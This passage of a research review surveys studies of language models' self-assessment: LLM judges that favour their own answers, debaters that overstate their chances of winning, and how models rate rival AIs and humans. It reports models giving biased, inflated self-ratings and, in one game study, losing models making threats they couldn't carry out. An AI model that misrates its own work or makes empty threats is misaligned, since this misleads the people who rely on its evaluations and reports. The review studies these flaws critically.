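The Yi judge gave its own family slightly less than half of the wins, but the other judges gave Yi's answers even less support, so the Yi judge looks neutral only if we ignore their verdicts. Qwen's judge appears the most biased if we consider only how much it supported Qwen, but much of that support was deserved. Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answers avoids both mistakes.

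Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. On average, a judge gave each token about twice as much probability when the text came from its own family. Controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Adding human judgments of quality hardly changed the estimate, although the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Familiarity therefore looks like a large part of the explanation, but the analysis doesn't prove that it causes the preference.

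More direct evidence comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues, who had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Rewriting makes an answer less familiar and harder to recognize, so this result supports either explanation.

Models don't always favour others from their own family when judging. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked for this bias by having large models judge smaller ones. Gemma rated its smaller relative 3.8 points higher than the other judges did, and Llama rated its own 2.6 points higher, but Qwen rated its own 2.8 points lower.

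### What does a label change?

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues separated the effect of being told who wrote something from the effect of the text. They gave ten recent models the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters. Each model chose the 20 it found most useful for a story, and did this 30 times. All ten then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The wording of the elements was fixed, so no model could recognize its own prose.

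Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. They also excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings for each quality falling on two neighbouring scores. The remaining preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

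They next paired one of a judge's own selections with one of another model's that the judge had rated about equally. The judge then rated each selection twice more, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

| Who made the selection | Average rating when labelled as the judge's own | Average rating when labelled as another model's |
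|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the rating by about 0.43 points, while the real source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. This gap can come from overrating "own" selections, underrating the others, or both, as a comparison with each model's ratings without labels shows. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its ratings of "own" selections by 0.28 points and hardly changed its ratings of the others. GPT-5.5 hardly changed its ratings of "own" selections but lowered the others by 0.34. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised "own" selections by 0.30 and lowered the others by 0.34.

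A follow-up with research proposals found a less consistent effect. Telling a model that a proposal was its own raised its overall ratings by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and also raised its ratings for novelty, but lowered its ratings for feasibility by about 0.1.

These experiments show that a label can cause bias, but most judges see answers without labels. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity can't be very important, since models didn't favour their own unlabelled selections even though each model's choices were characteristic. But every selection came from the same 200 sentences, so the experiment couldn't test whether judges prefer their own wording.

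Current models seem to favour their own answers when they judge ordinary text that isn't labelled with its author. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places.

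Comparing the ranks different judges give the same answer removes the effect of its quality, but not the effect of errors that a judge shares with the answer. A model that wrongly treats a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it, then rank other answers by whether they recommend it too. The model could therefore favour its own answer even if it didn't recognize the text as its own.

When Ansari and colleagues showed the names of the models, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. A name such as "Claude Opus 5" helps a judge identify its own answer only if the judge knows which model it is, and a model's reputation may also affect every judge that sees its name. Either could explain why this result seems to conflict with the effect of the "own" label.

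### Some judges underrate themselves

Self-preference varies so much between models that an average is a poor guide to any particular judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) measured it in 20 models using 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer out of ten. Each judge then compared its own answers with others that had scored within 0.25 points of them. The researchers counted how often the judge chose its own answer both when it came first and when it came second, then subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons between other models' answers.

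Seven of the models couldn't reliably choose the better of two answers even when the difference in quality was large. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by at least 8 points, four underrated themselves by at least 8 points and three fell in between. The table shows some of these 13:

| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
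| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

The baseline corrects for judges that change their minds when the order of the answers changes. It doesn't remove general preferences for certain styles, although Yang, Hu and colleagues say it does. For every pair of other models' answers, the baseline averages how often the judge consistently chooses the first and how often it consistently chooses the second. The result is always half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would therefore still appear to favour itself.

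Older models also varied widely in how they rated themselves. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten judges rated models with the Elo system used in chess. GPT-4o rated itself 38% below the average rating it received from the other judges, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% above its own average from the others.

The direction of a model's bias may also depend on the task and the method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly underrated itself on everyday requests, but Ansari and colleagues found that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 favoured its own medical answers. It is therefore risky to assume that all Claude models underrate themselves.

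### Can the bias be reduced?

Yang, Hu and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. In four models with strong self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The bias fell by 70% in LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average reduction in the other three must have been much smaller.

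Having models reason before they give a verdict has had mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more. Yang, Hu and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes increased the bias slightly.

Using a judge that isn't being tested avoids direct self-preference. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends this but warns that some bias may remain because different models learn from overlapping data. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's members altered 18.5% of verdicts compared with a balanced panel.

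Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. This raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. The method works best when the judges' biases differ. If most of them prefer long answers, it could shift the other judges' ratings in favour of long answers too.

Given the results of Chae and colleagues, removing labels that identify an answer as the judge's own is an easy precaution. Removing them is harder when a model revises its own work, because the conversation usually shows who wrote each message. Labels may also affect a model's confidence that an answer is right. A later section covers this effect, called ownership bias.

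### Does self-preference predict overconfidence in contests?

None of these studies tests whether models that favour their own answers when judging also overestimate their chances of winning a contest. The two could be related, since both involve rating oneself too highly relative to someone else. But a judge reads both answers and can be influenced by familiar wording, whereas a model predicting the result of a game has no answers to read yet and has to estimate how well each side will play.

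Researchers could test the connection by measuring self-preference in a group of models, then asking the same models to estimate their chances of winning before a series of debates or games. If the two biases have a common cause, LongCat-Flash-Chat should overestimate its chances more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. Researchers would have to compare each model's estimates with its actual win rate, and include contests with an objective winner, such as chess, where a biased judge can't affect the result.

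## Do models expect to win debates and games more often than they do?

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) applied the test of summed win probabilities, described earlier, to ten leading models of early 2025. Pairs of different models held 60 three-round debates on six policy motions. After each of its speeches, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained the rating. AI judges later decided the winners.

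The researchers also had models debate copies of themselves under three conditions: an ordinary debate, one in which the researchers told the copies that each had an even chance of winning, and one in which the copies could see each other's ratings. Confidence rose as the debates went on in all three conditions, as it did in the debates between different models. The table leaves out the debates with visible ratings, and its sums are twice the averages.

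| Debate | Average first rating | Average final rating | Sum of both sides, first | Sum of both sides, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 1.46 | 1.67 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 1.28 | 1.50 |
| Copies told the odds were even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 1.00 | 1.14 |

By the end of the debates between different models, debaters rated their chance of winning at 83.3% on average, which implies 167 wins for every 100 debates. A debater that always stated 83.3% and won half the time would have a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

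The paper also reports that both sides were confident in 61.7% of debates, but it describes this figure in one place as the share of debates between different models in which both sides put their chances of winning above 75%, and in another as the share of all debates in which both put them above 50%. The first claim is much stronger than the second, so the averages are safer evidence.

### Could both sides have been right?

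The side opposing the motion won about 70% of these debates. If the models had known this, fair ratings would have been 70% when opposing the motion and 30% when defending it, which still average 50%.

The advantage does affect how the error is split between the two sides. If both sides state a 73% chance of winning, the opposition is about right and the side defending the motion is 43 points too high. The average error would be the same if each side were 23 points too high.

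Differences in ability don't justify an average self-rating above 50% either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports debates in which each pair of models argued both sides, so that neither gained from an easier position. OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 76% of the time. Accurate ratings of their chances against each other would therefore have been 76% from o3 and 24% from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which average 50%.

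The AI judges often disagreed about who had won, so it is hard to say which models were the most overconfident. With 60 debates and ten models, each model took part in only 12 on average. Even with perfect judges, the margin of error on a win rate from 12 debates is about 28 percentage points. However, unreliable judging doesn't justify high confidence ratings. If noisy verdicts mean the better debater wins only 60% of the time, even a debater that is certain it argued better should put its chance of winning at 60%.

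A more serious objection is that the two sides had different information. Each model rated itself after giving its own speech but before reading its opponent's speech from that round. Two models that had both just written strong speeches might each reasonably feel ahead, like the two card players with strong hands in the earlier example. But such cases should balance out over many debates. In the card game, the sum of the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.35, so its average over 60 games should usually fall within about 0.09 of 1. The debaters' first ratings averaged 1.46. The debates weren't fully independent, since they shared motions and models, but a gap that large would still be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

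The rise in confidence is also hard to justify. New arguments should make some debaters more confident and others less, and a well-calibrated pair's average should stay at 50% throughout. In debates between different models, the average error instead grew from 22.9 to 33.3 points.

Neglecting the opponent's unseen reply could help explain why models' ratings were high, but it doesn't easily explain why they rose. At its first rating, a model had read only its own first speech. By its final rating, it had read three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's. If neglecting the unseen reply were the whole explanation, models should have been most overconfident at the start.

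### Were the ratings really bets?

The ratings that the paper calls "bets" were stated win probabilities, not stakes. A model using the Kelly rule would stake 72.9% of its bankroll at even odds only if it estimated its chance of winning at 86%.

The models seem to have understood the scale as a probability rather than the size of a bet. When the researchers told them that the odds were even, their first ratings averaged 50.0%, whereas a Kelly bettor with an even chance at even odds would have staked nothing.

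The numbers might have been different if the models had placed real wagers. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), models estimated the likelihood of future events and then bet on them at market odds. Their bets were often irrational given their own estimates. The debate results therefore show that models overstate their odds of winning, but not how much they would risk on a debate.

Bluffing probably doesn't explain the private ratings, since the opponent couldn't see them. A debater might gain from sounding confident in public, though. *CRAwDAD* (2025), in which two models debated questions about cause and effect, found that a model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent stated higher confidence. But the more confident opponent may also have had better arguments, so the stated confidence may not have persuaded the model.

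### Are human debaters any better?

The debate paper reports that human debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. That is well below the initial 72.9% for models debating a different model, but almost the same as the 64.1% for models debating a copy of themselves. The human figure is a single average, so it can't show whether people's confidence rises during a debate as the models' did. It also comes from a different competition with different opponents. If stronger debaters were more likely to give forecasts, some of their confidence above 50% would have been justified.

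The human data come from *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, which compared US college debaters' predictions with their results. The study tested a theory that some overconfidence persists because confident people perform better. Experienced debaters were still overconfident, but they were better than beginners at predicting which debates they would win. The debate experiment can't show whether models are similar, because the models' average ratings don't show whether eventual winners gave higher ratings than losers.

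People can know their own skill level and still be too optimistic. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned their actual results afterwards. They knew how they compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, yet their predictions stayed too high. The copies that began at 50.0% and ended at 57.1% are a rough parallel. They had been given the correct odds, so ignorance of the opponent's ability can't explain the increase.

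One possible cause is that arguing for a position makes it seem stronger. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied this at international debating competitions, where the organizers assign sides at random. Debaters became more confident in the position they had to defend and more inclined to believe factual claims that supported it. The effect persisted after an hour of debate and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. The researchers also asked debaters how likely other teams on the same side were to win, to separate debaters' confidence in the position from confidence in their own skill.

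A model that has just written three speeches for one side may be affected in a similar way, since it produces its rating by continuing a text full of arguments in its favour. This would explain why confidence rose even in the debates with stated odds. Researchers could test the idea by showing a third copy of the model the same transcript at the same point and asking it to rate the same side. If the observer were less confident than the debater, taking part in the debate would have to be the cause. If the two agreed, the missing speech or a general habit of stating high numbers would be a better explanation.

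Another possible explanation doesn't involve persuasion. The effect of difficulty that Moore and Healy found also appears when people judge their chances in competitions. *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism* (Windschitl, Rose and colleagues, 2008) links it to a tendency to think mostly about oneself. A modern language model can easily write a fluent speech on a policy motion, so each debater may judge its chances by its own performance and fail to account for the task being just as easy for its opponent.

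Unlike self-persuasion, this explanation predicts that the two sides' estimates will add up to less than 1 in a contest both find very difficult, such as a debate in an obscure language. The debate experiment can't test this because it didn't vary the difficulty.

### Which prompts reduced the rise?

The researchers tried two other changes to the prompt. One asked the model to consider how it could lose, and the other described its opponent as highly skilled. Both reduced the increase in confidence:

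| Debate | Rise from first to final rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Copies of one model, ordinary prompt | 11.1 |
| Different models, ordinary prompt | 10.4 |
| Copies told the odds were even | 7.1 |
| Debaters told the opponent was highly skilled | 6.7 |
| Debaters asked to consider how they could lose | 3.05 |

Asking models to consider how they could lose limited the rise in their confidence the most, a result similar to that of the bug-finding prompt in the coding experiments by Kaddour and colleagues. Asking for reasons against success seems to counteract a tendency to consider only reasons to expect it. But a smaller rise doesn't make the ratings accurate. A model that starts at 65% and gains only 3 points still ends 18 points too high on average. Only telling models that they had even odds brought their first ratings down to the right level, so the obvious next experiment is to combine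 that with asking them to consider losing.

As with the bug-finding prompt, the request would help someone decide when to drop a losing argument only if it lowered eventual losers' ratings more than eventual winners'. Testing this would require more reliable verdicts than the AI judges provided.

Another weakness of describing the opponent is that even a false description affects the model's rating. A model that lowers its rating against a weak opponent because the prompt calls that opponent an expert is only following a hint. In debates between copies of the same model, the hint at least applies equally to both sides.

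### Do newer models do the same?

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models released in 2026. Some recent models are better calibrated on exam questions, as described earlier, and this might carry over to debates. However, the agents in *EmbodiedMonitor* included 2026 models and still overestimated how well they would do.

The closest recent evidence is about models' confidence in their answers rather than in winning. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), copies of a model discussed whether claims were supported by evidence and rated their confidence in each round. Their confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with being right. Answers given with 90% to 100% confidence were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence. The discussion helped a little, raising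 the AUROC from 0.535 to 0.606.

The strong link between rounds suggests that models don't reassess a question from scratch after hearing from others. If debaters also start from their previous rating, an inflated first rating will persist, but that wouldn't explain why it grows.

The *CRAwDAD* debates also suggest overconfidence. Models that defended an answer expressed no more uncertainty after criticism than before it, and neither of the two models ever stated less than 60% confidence. These results are harder to interpret because the prompt told the models to be confident. But the models still started with lower confidence on harder types of question, so the instruction didn't completely hide their uncertainty.

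### Forecasts in games

The rules of games such as chess determine the winner, so unreliable judges are not a problem. Yet very few studies ask a model to predict how well it will do in a game and then compare the prediction with the result.

One exception comes from a study led by the psychologist Trent Cash at Carnegie Mellon University. His team asked people and four language models how confident they were about several tasks, including trivia, predicting American football results and a Pictionary-like game of identifying images, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*. Both people and models were overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people tended to lower their estimates of how they had done. The models tended, if anything, to become more overconfident, even when they had done badly, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots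 Remain Overconfident*.

The increase after a poor performance resembles the rise during debates, but the image game has no opponent. It tests only whether a model overestimates its own score, while predicting a win also requires judging the opponent. The football questions are about matches the model doesn't play in.

A game with hidden information comes closer to a forecast of victory. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had models play a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. The royal piece is the king at first, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece, and can do so again 15 moves after each transfer. On every turn, the model chose a move and estimated how likely each of several enemy pieces was to be royal. The game's records later showed which piece it was.

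Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. If its estimates were well calibrated, at least 31 of those pieces should have been royal, but only one was. The results were similar in two separate batches of games, with 0 of 22 correct in the first and 1 of 40 in the second.

Joshi presents this as a test of beliefs about a hidden piece, but it is also informative about expectations of winning, because capturing the royal piece ends the game. If a model gives a piece a 50% chance of being royal and then captures it, it has implied a 50% chance of winning on that move. These implied forecasts were wrong 61 times out of 62.

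The task is difficult partly because players have a reason to protect their royal piece, so pieces within easy reach are less likely to be royal. A good forecaster would allow for this. At the moment of capture, the model's Brier score was 0.145, far worse than the 0.020 it would have scored by giving every remaining enemy piece the same chance of being royal.

This result does not show how language models typically behave. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also had the worst Brier score of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench*. Four other configurations, using GPT-5 mini and larger Gemini models, showed a weaker version of the same pattern, but with only 8 to 24 confident captures each. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a larger budget for written reasoning changed its result almost as much as switching to a very different model.

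### Why records of wins are not enough

Joshi points out that a model can hold badly mistaken beliefs during a game and still win, so rankings based on results won't reveal those mistakes. Kaggle's Game Arena, a public competition between models that has included chess, poker and the team game Werewolf, ranks models only by results. Joshi also describes MafiaScope, in which models play a team game with hidden roles and are asked after every public statement who they think has which role. Their answers show how well they read the other players, but not whether they expect their team to win.

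*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) ran 50 tournaments between seven models. One of its measures compares what a model says about the strength of its hand with the true odds, estimated by dealing out the remaining cards many times. It records the size of the error but not its direction, so it can't separate overconfidence from underconfidence. Judging a hand also differs from predicting a win, because the other players might fold. A player with a 20% chance of holding the best hand might therefore have a 60% chance of winning the money.

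Chess software can estimate the chance of winning from any position. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) used such estimates to grade models' moves, but didn't ask the models for their own. That question would be easy to add, but the software's estimate would be the wrong standard for judging the answers. GPT-4.1 mini made a serious blunder on 31% of its moves, each lowering its estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. A model that plays like this could correctly expect to lose from a position where the software gives it a 90% chance of winning.

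A third kind of forecast concerns players in general. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), models read the rules of unfamiliar board games and estimated how likely the first player was to win if both sides played reasonably, and separately how likely a draw was. Researchers could turn this into a test of self-assessment by repeating the question with the words "you are the first player" added. Any difference between the two answers would show how much better the model rates itself than a reasonable player, and a series of games would show whether that rating is accurate.

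The messages models send each other during a game are a poor substitute for private forecasts. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for two models that can exchange messages, losing models almost never conceded gracefully, and 28% of their messages in losing endgames made threats they couldn't carry out. These threats may have been bluffs by models that knew they were losing, or sincere mistakes about the state of the game. Asking the models for a private estimate of their chances alongside each message would help distinguish the two.

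Existing benchmarks could easily provide better evidence if models forecast their chances beforehand, because the benchmarks already record the results. In *Poker Arena*, Claude Opus 4.6 won 14 of the 50 tournaments and Kimi K2 won three. Well-calibrated forecasts before each tournament would have averaged about 28% for Claude and 6% for Kimi, and all seven models' forecasts should have added up to about 100%. If every model had expected to win as often as Claude won, the total would have been 196%.

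*LLM CHESS* would be an especially useful setting for asking models to predict their own results. Its first stage pits each model against an opponent that chooses its moves at random. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of these games on average. They rarely lost by checkmate, but in 72% of games they failed to follow the instructions for making a move, and most of the rest were draws. A model that considered only its knowledge of chess would probably expect to win nearly every game, and would be wrong mainly because it overlooked these failures to follow instructions. With 30 games per model, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 18 points, which is small enough to detect an error that large but not a modest one. Measuring a bias of 10 points for a single model would take at least roughly 100 games.

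## How do models rate rival AI systems and human opponents?

A model's estimate of its chance of winning depends partly on how it rates its opponent. The debate experiments didn't measure that rating separately, so the inflated estimates could have come from models overrating themselves, underrating their opponents, or both. Other studies have measured how models rate AI systems and people, either through direct questions or from how the models play against them.

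### How well do models know other AI systems?

Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate what share of a benchmark's questions an AI system would answer correctly. The prompt gave the system's name, developer, release date and settings, a few sample questions, and some solved examples. Claude's estimate was about as accurate as one based on four to eight of the system's graded answers.

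GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon did the same task. Across 4,181 pairs of systems that had attempted the same benchmark, all three models rated the better system higher 77% to 80% of the time, whereas always picking the newer system is correct 64% of the time. When each benchmark counts equally, regardless of how many pairs it supplies, the figures are 71% to 75% for the models and 63% for picking the newer system.

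Most of Claude's information came from the system's name. In a larger set of cases, Claude ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly with the name alone and 82.0% with the full description. In a smaller test without the name, developer or release date, its estimates were barely better than a constant guess of 50%. A statistical formula that used the developer, the release date and clues in the name, such as "mini" for a small model or a higher version number for a later one, ordered only 74.4% of pairs correctly. Claude therefore seems to have learned how particular systems perform, presumably from text about them in its training data.

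If Claude relies on its training data to compare systems, it should know less about those released after that data ends. On a public table of benchmark scores, Claude ordered pairs of systems correctly more often than ranking by release date did, by 16 percentage points for older systems but only 8 for newer ones. Missing information may not be the whole reason, because the formula's performance fell by about as much. The newer systems were harder for any method to order from names and dates.

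On newer systems, Claude's remaining advantage over ranking by release date came from comparing Anthropic and OpenAI systems with other developers' systems. Within either group, it did no better than ranking by release date. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ends, its accuracy in ordering pairs was only 2 percentage points higher than that of ranking by release date, a difference that could easily be chance.

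This matters for contests because a model is always released after its training data ends, and so are many of its closest rivals. In a pilot with 13 cases involving systems released in or after June 2026, the month Claude's training data ends, Claude's typical error was 30 percentage points, compared with 32 for guessing 50% every time.

### Do models favour their own developer's systems?

Ordering systems correctly doesn't show that a model rates itself fairly. Shan and colleagues' main measure, K, is the share of the true differences between systems that the forecasts explain, and it ranged from 50% to 89% on seven benchmarks. Apart from a correction for the limited number of questions, the formula is

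K = 1 − (variance of the forecast errors) / (variance of the true accuracies)

The average error does not affect variance. If three systems score 50%, 60% and 70%, and a model forecasts 70%, 80% and 90%, every forecast is 20 points too high, but K is still a perfect 100%. If a model overrated only itself among 25 systems, K would fall slightly, but readers couldn't tell from K which system caused the fall.

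The forecasts themselves could be more informative. Shan and colleagues released 1,514 of Claude's, but the systems' true accuracies are in a restricted database. Someone with access could calculate Claude's average error separately for Anthropic's systems and everyone else's. A larger overestimate for Anthropic's systems might mean that Claude favours them, or that they do worse on these benchmarks than their reputation suggests. GPT's and Gemini's forecasts for the same systems would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers haven't released them, apart from a few comparisons made during development.

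Studies that ask models to compare themselves with a rival record the ratings but not whether they are accurate, so a model that rates itself above or below its rival may be right. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), models rated themselves against a peer on a scale from −2 to +2. Grok-3-mini gave itself the highest average rating and described itself as "the more dependable one". Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the peer above itself more often than any other model did.

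*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used a word-association test to measure how readily models pair their own name with "good" and a competitor's with "bad". Some versions gave the model a false identity, which helps show whether it favours a particular name or whichever name it takes to be its own. A model can prefer its own name without expecting to win, and the models in Todasco's betting experiment never bet on themselves.

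### A game that reveals what players expect

In the "guess two-thirds of the average" game, every player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others all work that out and choose 33, the best guess is 22, and if they all choose 22, it is about 15. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own number. A low guess therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason through many steps.

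Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play a guessing game against three kinds of imagined opponent: humans, "other AI models" and "AI models like you". Each model made 50 guesses against each kind. The table shows the median guesses for eight of the models.

| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" | Classed as self-aware |
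|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| o3 | 22 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 | No |

Kim classed 21 of the 28 models as self-aware, meaning they changed their strategy in the expected way when the opponent changed. The median guess among these 21 was 20 against humans and 0 against both other AI models and models like themselves. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves as the most rational players, followed by other AIs and then humans.

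Of the 28 models tested, 23 guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans. All 21 models classed as self-aware guessed lower against AIs, but that isn't evidence by itself because it was a condition for the classification.

### Do models rank themselves above other AIs?

The evidence for the top of the ranking is much weaker. Across the 21 models, the difference between guesses against other AIs and guesses against "AI models like you" had a median of zero and a mean of 1.15 points. Twelve models usually guessed 0 in both conditions and couldn't go any lower, a limitation that Kim acknowledges. The other nine had lower median guesses against models like themselves.

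The classification also favoured this result because a model could not count as self-aware if its median guess was higher against models like itself than against other AIs. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed this test by half a point. Including all 28 models reduces the average difference from 1.15 points to 0.45, mostly because of very odd guesses by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

A slight tendency remains even without this selection. In 23 of the 28 models, the mean guess was lower against models like themselves than against other AIs, and in four it was higher. But a lower guess doesn't necessarily mean that a model rates its own reasoning above that of other AIs. "Other AI models" could include weak ones, while "AI models like you" describes a narrower group. If nine opponents guess 0 and one weak opponent guesses 33, the average is about 3, so the best guess is about 2. If all ten opponents guess 0, the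 best guess is 0. A difference of 1 or 2 points could therefore reflect just the chance of meeting a weak player.

Another possibility is that the model expects its copies to coordinate. If every player is the same, each can expect the others to choose whatever number it chooses, and 0 is the obvious number to agree on because nobody gains by moving away from it. Some people reason like this about AI opponents. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the game for money, and 11 of them chose 0 against ChatGPT and Claude. Six of the 11 explained that the chatbots could reason their way to 0, but four expected the chatbots to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. A guess of 0 therefore doesn't show whether a player expects its opponents to reason well or to cooperate.

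### Is a guess of 20 against humans too high?

Kim writes that the models strongly expect humans to be inferior at strategic reasoning. But the best guess depends on how people actually play, and the students tested by Barak and Costa-Gomes chose 29 on average against other people. Two-thirds of 29 is about 19, so in a large group of such students a guess of 20 would have been nearly perfect, while a guess of 0, which assumes that everyone reasons perfectly, would usually have lost. The ideal guess is a little lower in a small group, because a player's own number pulls down the average.

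The guesses against AIs were less accurate. Kim's table shows that the 28 models' mean guesses against other AIs averaged about 9, so the winning number in a game between all of them would have been about 6. The 12 models that usually guessed 0 would have guessed too low because they expected too much of their opponents. They may have imagined playing only against advanced models, in which case 0 was a good guess. In either case, their guesses don't suggest that they underrate rival AIs.

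The students also overestimated AI. They guessed 23 on average against GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, but both chatbots had chosen 50.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct test, in which models play this game against real people's recorded choices and are scored by how often they win. It also includes other tasks in which models predict what people will do. General-purpose models predicted the average person's response better than models trained specifically on behavioural data, but they underestimated how much people differ from one another. This error does little harm in a game about averages, but it could do much more when a model faces a single opponent who may be far from average, as in a negotiation or in the simulated crises discussed later, where models forecast an adversary's next move.

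### Is a persona a rival?

Xu and colleagues adapted Moore and Healy's overplacement experiment for Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model looked at ten science questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly. It answered them in separate prompts. The researchers also asked each model how many of the questions an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person could answer. To get an "actual" score for each of these people, they told the model to answer the questions in that role.

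All three models overrated the expert by more than they overrated themselves, and rated the layman too low by comparison. Llama and GPT-4o also rated the randomly chosen person too low, while Claude was roughly even. In Moore and Healy's terms, the models underplaced themselves relative to experts and overplaced themselves relative to laymen. Xu and colleagues use the opposite labels because they reverse the subtraction, as mentioned earlier.

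These labels depend on treating the persona's score as a real opponent's score, which it isn't. A model told to answer as a layman can still use the physics it has learned, and Xu and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed from one persona to another. Suppose a model predicts a score of 60% for itself and 30% for a layman, then scores 40%. If it also scores 40% when answering as the layman, it has no lead, so it seems to have overplaced itself by 30 points. But a real layman guessing among four options would get about 25%. Against that opponent, the model leads by 15 points and has overplaced itself by only 15. The experiment could therefore count an accurate low estimate of laymen's scores as an error.

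The experiment is better evidence that the models' estimates depend on labels. When Xu and colleagues assigned a race, gender and age instead, Llama's and Claude's estimates varied with the description, although accuracy again barely changed. GPT-4o's estimates varied less. A model that gives lower estimates for a "layman" might also give lower estimates for an opponent with an unimpressive name. This is plausible because Claude relied on names in the benchmark forecasts.

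Self-estimates also depended on how the model was asked for them. On 100 hard factual questions, GPT-4o stated 87% confidence on average when it gave its answers and confidence together, but got 31% right. When it estimated its score without answering, it expected 25% and got 36%. Seeing its own answers may make a model more confident, which would make pre-game forecasts lower than ratings made after a first speech or move. However, GPT-4o also judged questions in groups when it estimated without answering, so answering may not be the only cause of the difference.

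### Do models know more about themselves than about others?

Moore and Healy's explanation of overplacement assumes that people know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether this is true of language models. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which questions each of them would get right on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The predictor was given only the question in one version and both the question and the answer in the other.

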